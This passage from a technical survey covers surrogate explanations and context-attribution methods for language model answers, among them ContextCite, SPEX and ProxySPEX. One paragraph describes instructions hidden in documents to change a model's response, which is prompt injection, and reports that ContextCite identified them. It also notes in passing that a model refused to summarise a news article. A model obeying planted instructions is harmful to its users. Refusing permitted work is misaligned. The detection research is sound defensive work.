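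The region an explanation covers can become tiny as features are added. In one example, the data lie on three concentric spheres, and f gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear explanation in a ball either has a local loss of at least 1/6 or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that fraction is less than one in a billion. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect a similar problem with explanations of photographs. An anchor for an image, for instance, holds over a region of composite pictures that contains almost no natural photographs.

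The lower bound is a worst case, so it doesn't rule out auditing particular models with few data points. The framework also excludes Shapley values, which don't come with a region, and it fits LIME only if someone states the region the linear surrogate is supposed to describe. Most importantly, it assumes the auditor can't query f. A regulator with that access could generate any number of inputs inside a region, however small, though without good data many of them might be unrealistic. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg stress that passing the audit isn't enough for trust, because an explanation with a small local loss can still mislead in other ways.

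### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that no test of faithfulness can justify a surrogate where people's liberty or health is at stake. A perfectly faithful surrogate would be a readable copy of f, so nobody would need f any more. Any other surrogate is wrong about f on some inputs, and a person who can't tell which ones can't trust any of the explanations, or f, even if the surrogate agrees with f on 90% of inputs.

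Her second argument is that a surrogate can match f's outputs while relying on features that f doesn't use. Most models that predict rearrest use age and criminal history but not race. Because race is correlated with both in the data, a surrogate could predict f's outputs well from race and wrongly attribute a black defendant's predicted rearrest to his race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores for the risk of reoffending and included race as a feature. She would call such surrogates summaries of predictions instead of explanations.

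Philosophers have mostly answered the first argument. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, notes that scientists routinely use idealisations, which distort reality on purpose, and that a theory has never had to be strictly true to be useful. She therefore tries to separate idealisations from deceptive explanations. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) adds that an approximation keeps its value if its users know where it departs from the truth, state its scope and test its predictions.

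These conditions are reasonable, but LIME's default output doesn't meet them. An applicant who receives a list of weights can't tell where they stop holding, whereas an engineer who ignores air resistance knows roughly when it will matter. Software can easily remove part of Rudin's 10% by comparing g(x) with f(x) and withholding any explanation that gets the applicant's own label wrong. The rest concerns what would happen if her circumstances changed, and for that she needs a surrogate that is faithful across a stated region.

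The second argument is harder to answer because it raises the same choice between independent and realistic perturbations as KernelSHAP. LIME samples tabular features independently of each other, which lets a surrogate separate race from age and criminal history but relies on f's outputs for combinations that may be impossible. Realistic perturbations avoid those combinations but make it hard to separate race from the features correlated with it. Measuring agreement can't determine which sample to use, because a surrogate can score well on either.

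Other critics of Rudin question her alternative, the readable model. *No silver bullet* argues that people can't reliably read correct and concise explanations off such a model either. For example, a decision tree might split on time in the job first and then refuse everyone with a large debt on both branches, so the path for an applicant refused for debt includes a test that made no difference. The article also notes, however, that software can compute exact, irreducible explanations for trees and rule lists very efficiently, which is a considerable advantage over a surrogate of unknown fidelity.

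A lot therefore depends on how much less accurate a readable model would be. Rudin maintains that for tabular data with meaningful features the difference is often negligible, and reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. If so, a court choosing a tool could use the three rules, though a surrogate for COMPAS would still be useful to someone investigating it from outside.

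## ContextCite: surrogates for language model answers

The loan models and classifiers in the earlier examples return a probability or a label, but a language model returns text. Fitting a surrogate requires first turning that text into a number.

Suppose someone gives a language model some documents and a question, and wants to know which sentences in the documents led to its answer. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, fit a sparse linear surrogate as follows:

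1. Split the documents into sentences, each of which becomes a 0/1 feature.
2. Keep each sentence with probability 1/2 and delete the rest.
3. Run the model on the shortened documents and record the probability it now gives to its original answer.
4. Convert that probability into its logit, also called the log-odds.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 32 times, then fit the weights with Lasso.

In one example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, Llama-3-8B described January weather in Antarctica using a Wikipedia article with 98 sentences. It wrote that temperatures at McMurdo Station in January range from −26°C to −3°C. ContextCite gave two sentences about temperatures weights of 58.1 and 33.9, and the next highest weight was only 3.06. One of the two sentences gives McMurdo's average temperature as −26°C in August and −3°C in January, which the model wrongly combined into a range for January. A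 search for supporting sentences might have missed this one, but ContextCite identifies sentences that caused the answer, whether or not they support it.

### Turning an answer into a number

The fitting loss subtracts the surrogate's output from the model's, so both must be numbers. One way to get a number from the model is to generate a new answer from each shortened context and measure its similarity to the original answer. This requires a separate measure of similarity, and two answers can differ just because the model samples words at random.

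ContextCite avoids both problems by keeping the original answer fixed. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and assigns each possible next token a probability based on the text before it. The probability of the whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

This multiplication is a good reason to use log-odds. In an invented example, an answer has two halves, each based on a different sentence. Each half has a probability of 0.5 with its sentence and 0.01 without it. The table compares linear surrogates fitted to the probabilities and to the log-odds, with all four combinations of included and removed sentences weighted equally.

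| Sentences kept | Probability | Linear fit | Log-odds | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | 0.25 | 0.19 | −1.10 | −1.17 |
| only one | 0.005 | 0.065 | −5.29 | −5.22 |
| neither | 0.0001 | −0.06 | −9.21 | −9.28 |

Removing one sentence lowers the probability by 0.245 if the other is present and by 0.005 if it isn't, so no single weight can describe its effect. On the log-odds scale the two effects are 4.2 and 3.9, and one weight of about 4.1 fits both.

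### Equal weights for every perturbation

ContextCite uses no distance kernel. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe it as roughly LIME with a uniform kernel, and call the surrogate global because it covers every way of removing sentences. It is still local in the sense that its features are the sentences of one prompt and its target is one answer, so a new question about the same documents requires a new surrogate.

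In a context of 98 sentences, a typical perturbation removes about 49, and almost none removes fewer than 20. A weight therefore describes a sentence's average effect when about half of the others are missing, which may differ from its effect in the full context.

This helps when the documents repeat information. Suppose two sentences contain the same fact, and the log-odds of the answer are 4 if at least one is present and −4 if neither is. Removing one sentence from the full context does not change the log-odds, so a very narrow kernel would give both a weight near zero. With a uniform kernel, each sentence raises the log-odds by 8 in the half of the perturbations that lack the other, so both get a weight of 4. With five copies, each would get only 0.5, because the other four are rarely all missing. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also expect the linear surrogate to fail when many sentences contain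 the same information.

### How many calls it takes

The Antarctica example used 32 perturbations to fit 98 weights. With fewer perturbations than weights, ordinary least squares has no unique solution, but Lasso can still estimate the weights well if few sentences matter. To check whether few do, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed sentences one at a time and counted those that changed a statement's probability by a factor of two or more. For 95% of statements, the count was at most 11 when the model summarized news and at most 6 when it answered questions from Wikipedia articles, which averaged 103 sentences.

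If k of the d sentences matter, the number of perturbations needed grows like k × log(d). Going from 100 sentences to 1,000 with the same k therefore takes about 1.5 times as many calls, whereas removing each sentence in turn takes ten times as many. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many calls are enough to guarantee an approximation of the effect of removing each sentence, assuming a form of stability.

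Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimate that ContextCite takes 32 times as much compute as generating the answer. This is probably an overestimate, since the shortened prompts are about half as long as the original and scoring an existing answer takes less compute than writing one. The calls can run in parallel, and the same calls can be used to explain every statement in the answer. Even so, ContextCite may take too much compute for a service to explain every answer.

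### Two tests of fidelity

The first test, the log-probability drop, removes the k sentences with the largest weights from the full context:

drop = log p(answer, full context) − log p(answer, context without the top k)

A larger drop means the method found more influential sentences. The other test, the linear datamodeling score, uses new random subsets of the sentences. It adds up the weights of the sentences in each subset, then calculates the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities of the answer across the subsets.

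The correlation test uses contexts that lack about half their sentences, like those used to fit the surrogate, while the drop test uses contexts close to the full one. Neither tests whether the weights predict the size of an effect near the full context.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran both tests on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with k set to 1, 3 and 5. They used up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two of questions and one of news articles to summarise. ContextCite with 32 calls matched or beat every method in the first four rows of the table. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared it with KernelSHAP separately, using only the drop.

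| Method | Score for a sentence | Result against ContextCite |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | drop in log-probability when only that sentence is missing | no better, and needs one call per sentence |
| Attention | average attention weight on its tokens | close on Llama-3-8B, poor on Phi-3-mini |
| Gradient | size of the gradient with respect to its tokens | no better |
| Similarity | similarity in meaning to the answer | no better |
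| KernelSHAP | weight from a fit with the Shapley kernel | smaller drops, especially with few calls |

No method can beat leave-one-out on the drop test when k is 1, because leave-one-out measures exactly that drop for every sentence. ContextCite can at best match it, but needs far fewer model calls on a long article. The correlation test somewhat favours ContextCite because the test draws its perturbations from the distribution used in the fit. Cohen-Wang and colleagues didn't include LIME in the benchmark, so the results don't show whether a distance kernel would help.

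ContextCite also did better than the baselines in a smaller test on Llama-3-70B. Its correlations were lower when the features were words instead of sentences. A statement may depend on many words, and words depend on each other more than sentences do.

A third kind of evidence comes from instructions that Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid in documents to change the model's response. They checked whether ContextCite gave the hidden text the largest weight. It did in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B, and in 90% and 85% of cases in two much smaller sets for Phi-3-mini. In one apparent miss, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about a town, and ContextCite gave the largest weight to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire. This was arguably correct, because the model refused even without the hidden text.

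These tests all measure what contributed to the original response. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) makes this point about the drop. If the model learned a fact in training and doesn't rely on the documents for it, ContextCite can give a low weight to a sentence that states the fact plainly. Someone who wants a citation to check the fact against would need a different method.

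### Interactions between parts of a prompt

A linear surrogate can't represent an effect that two words have only together, like that of "not" and "bad" in the earlier example. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) therefore fits a surrogate with a coefficient for each important set of features. The surrogate adds the coefficient if an even number of the set's features remain in the input and subtracts it if an odd number remain.

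For example, let f be 1 if two words are both present and 0 otherwise. With s1, s2 and s12 as the signs for the first word, the second word and the pair, the exact surrogate is:

f = 0.25 − 0.25 × s1 − 0.25 × s2 + 0.25 × s12

A linear surrogate has no s12 term, so its R² can't exceed 0.67 if all four combinations count equally.

Finding the sets that matter is hard because 100 features have about 79 million sets of up to five. SPEX assumes that only a few of these sets have large coefficients. It chooses its perturbations so that the sets fall into 256 groups, most of which should contain at most one important set. It then systematically changes which features it masks. Each change flips or keeps the sign of a set's coefficient, depending on which features the set contains, so the pattern of signs identifies the set. An error-correcting code lets SPEX identify the set even if some signs are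 wrong.

For generated text, SPEX fits the average token log-probability of the original answer. Taking the logarithm also turns products into sums. Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on Llama-3.2-3B with two question-answering datasets, and on a smaller sentiment classifier. On long inputs, its R² was up to 20% higher than that of methods with one weight per feature.

SPEX was also used on GPT-4o mini, a closed model, with a modified trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. The model wrongly rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed most of the error to the two uses of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among both uses of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was answering the well-known version of the puzzle. This diagnosis is plausible, but it comes from one prompt.

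SPEX needs about 20,000 model calls for 100 features. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced this by about a factor of ten in *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when a large set of features matters, its smaller subsets usually matter too. Boosted decision trees learn such patterns well because they add one feature at a time. ProxySPEX fits boosted trees to the model's outputs for random perturbations, then extracts the largest interactions from the trees.

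| Method | Model class | Calls for 100 features | Language models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | sparse linear | 32 to 256 | Llama-3-8B and 70B, Mistral-7B, Phi-3-mini |
| SPEX | sparse interactions | about 20,000 | Llama-3.2-3B, GPT-4o mini |
| ProxySPEX | boosted trees, then sparse interactions | about 1,300 to 5,300 | Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B |

On average, ProxySPEX's R² was 15% to 25% higher than that of a Lasso surrogate with the same number of calls. ProxySPEX kept improving with more calls after Lasso had stopped. But even the shortest inputs used about 700 calls, so the results don't show that interactions are worth modelling with only 32 calls.

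The newest of these estimators, ProxySHAP, also starts from boosted trees but extracts the interactions much faster. For inputs with few features, it can also correct for what the trees missed, as Witter and colleagues did for Shapley values. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, report that ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets, including tables, images and text. They could calculate exact values by brute force only for inputs with up to 25 features, far fewer than the sentences in a typical Wikipedia article. For CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, they used 1,000 to 100,000 calls.

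Higher fidelity doesn't necessarily make an explanation easier to use. ProxySPEX needs around 200 coefficients to keep the fidelity of its trees, and 200 interactions are too many to read through to understand one answer. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that reading interactions by hand can be slow. They checked SPEX's interactions against sentences that people marked as necessary for an answer. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that those annotations are a flat list, so agreement with them doesn't show that the interactions make sense to people.

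### Damaged prompts and long answers

Deleting sentences can change the meaning of those that remain. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "He" refers to John. The surrogate may then attribute to the sentence about Charlie an effect that comes from this change in meaning. Masking half the words of a paragraph, as SPEX and ProxySPEX do in some of their tests, damages the text even more.

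Removing fewer features at a time would keep the prompts closer to normal. *RoPE-LIME* (2026) restores some of LIME's locality with sparse masks, whose size grows with the square root of the number of features. The paper describes a trade-off between locality and covering interactions, because two sentences that are rarely removed together provide little evidence about their joint effect.

A single score for a long answer also mixes changes in meaning with changes in wording. Suppose removing one sentence from the context makes the model phrase a 60-token answer differently, and the log-probability of each original token falls by 0.5, or 30 in total. Removing another sentence makes the model write "unsafe" instead of "safe", and the probability of "safe" falls from 0.9 to 0.01. This lowers the total log-probability by only 4.5, although it reverses the advice. Explaining that one word instead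 of the whole answer would solve this, and ContextCite can do so without further calls to the model.

ContextCite can miss the source of a statement when it explains only part of an answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues consider the answer "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The second statement follows from the first, and the first stays fixed while ContextCite removes sentences from the documents. The document that mentions 1990 may therefore get no weight when ContextCite explains the second statement.

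*Tokengeist* (2026) handles such chains in conversations between users and AI agents by tracing a statement to its sources, then tracing those sources to their own sources. This improved ContextCite's results on every measure for all four models tested. In one dataset, the typical conversation had 77 sentences and the surrogate was fitted to 64 perturbations, so Lasso could recover only a few sources at a time.

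All these methods need the probability of a given text, which many commercial services don't provide. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) worked with services that return only token log-probabilities. For services that return only text, *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adapts LIME to score how much the generated text deteriorates when sentences are missing. This again requires a measure of text quality or similarity, so the surrogate depends on that measure as well as on the model.

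The language models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and most have fewer than ten billion parameters. Many newer models write long passages of reasoning before they answer. If a method holds that reasoning fixed, the answer may depend almost entirely on the reasoning. The method could then give the documents little weight, even if the reasoning came from them.
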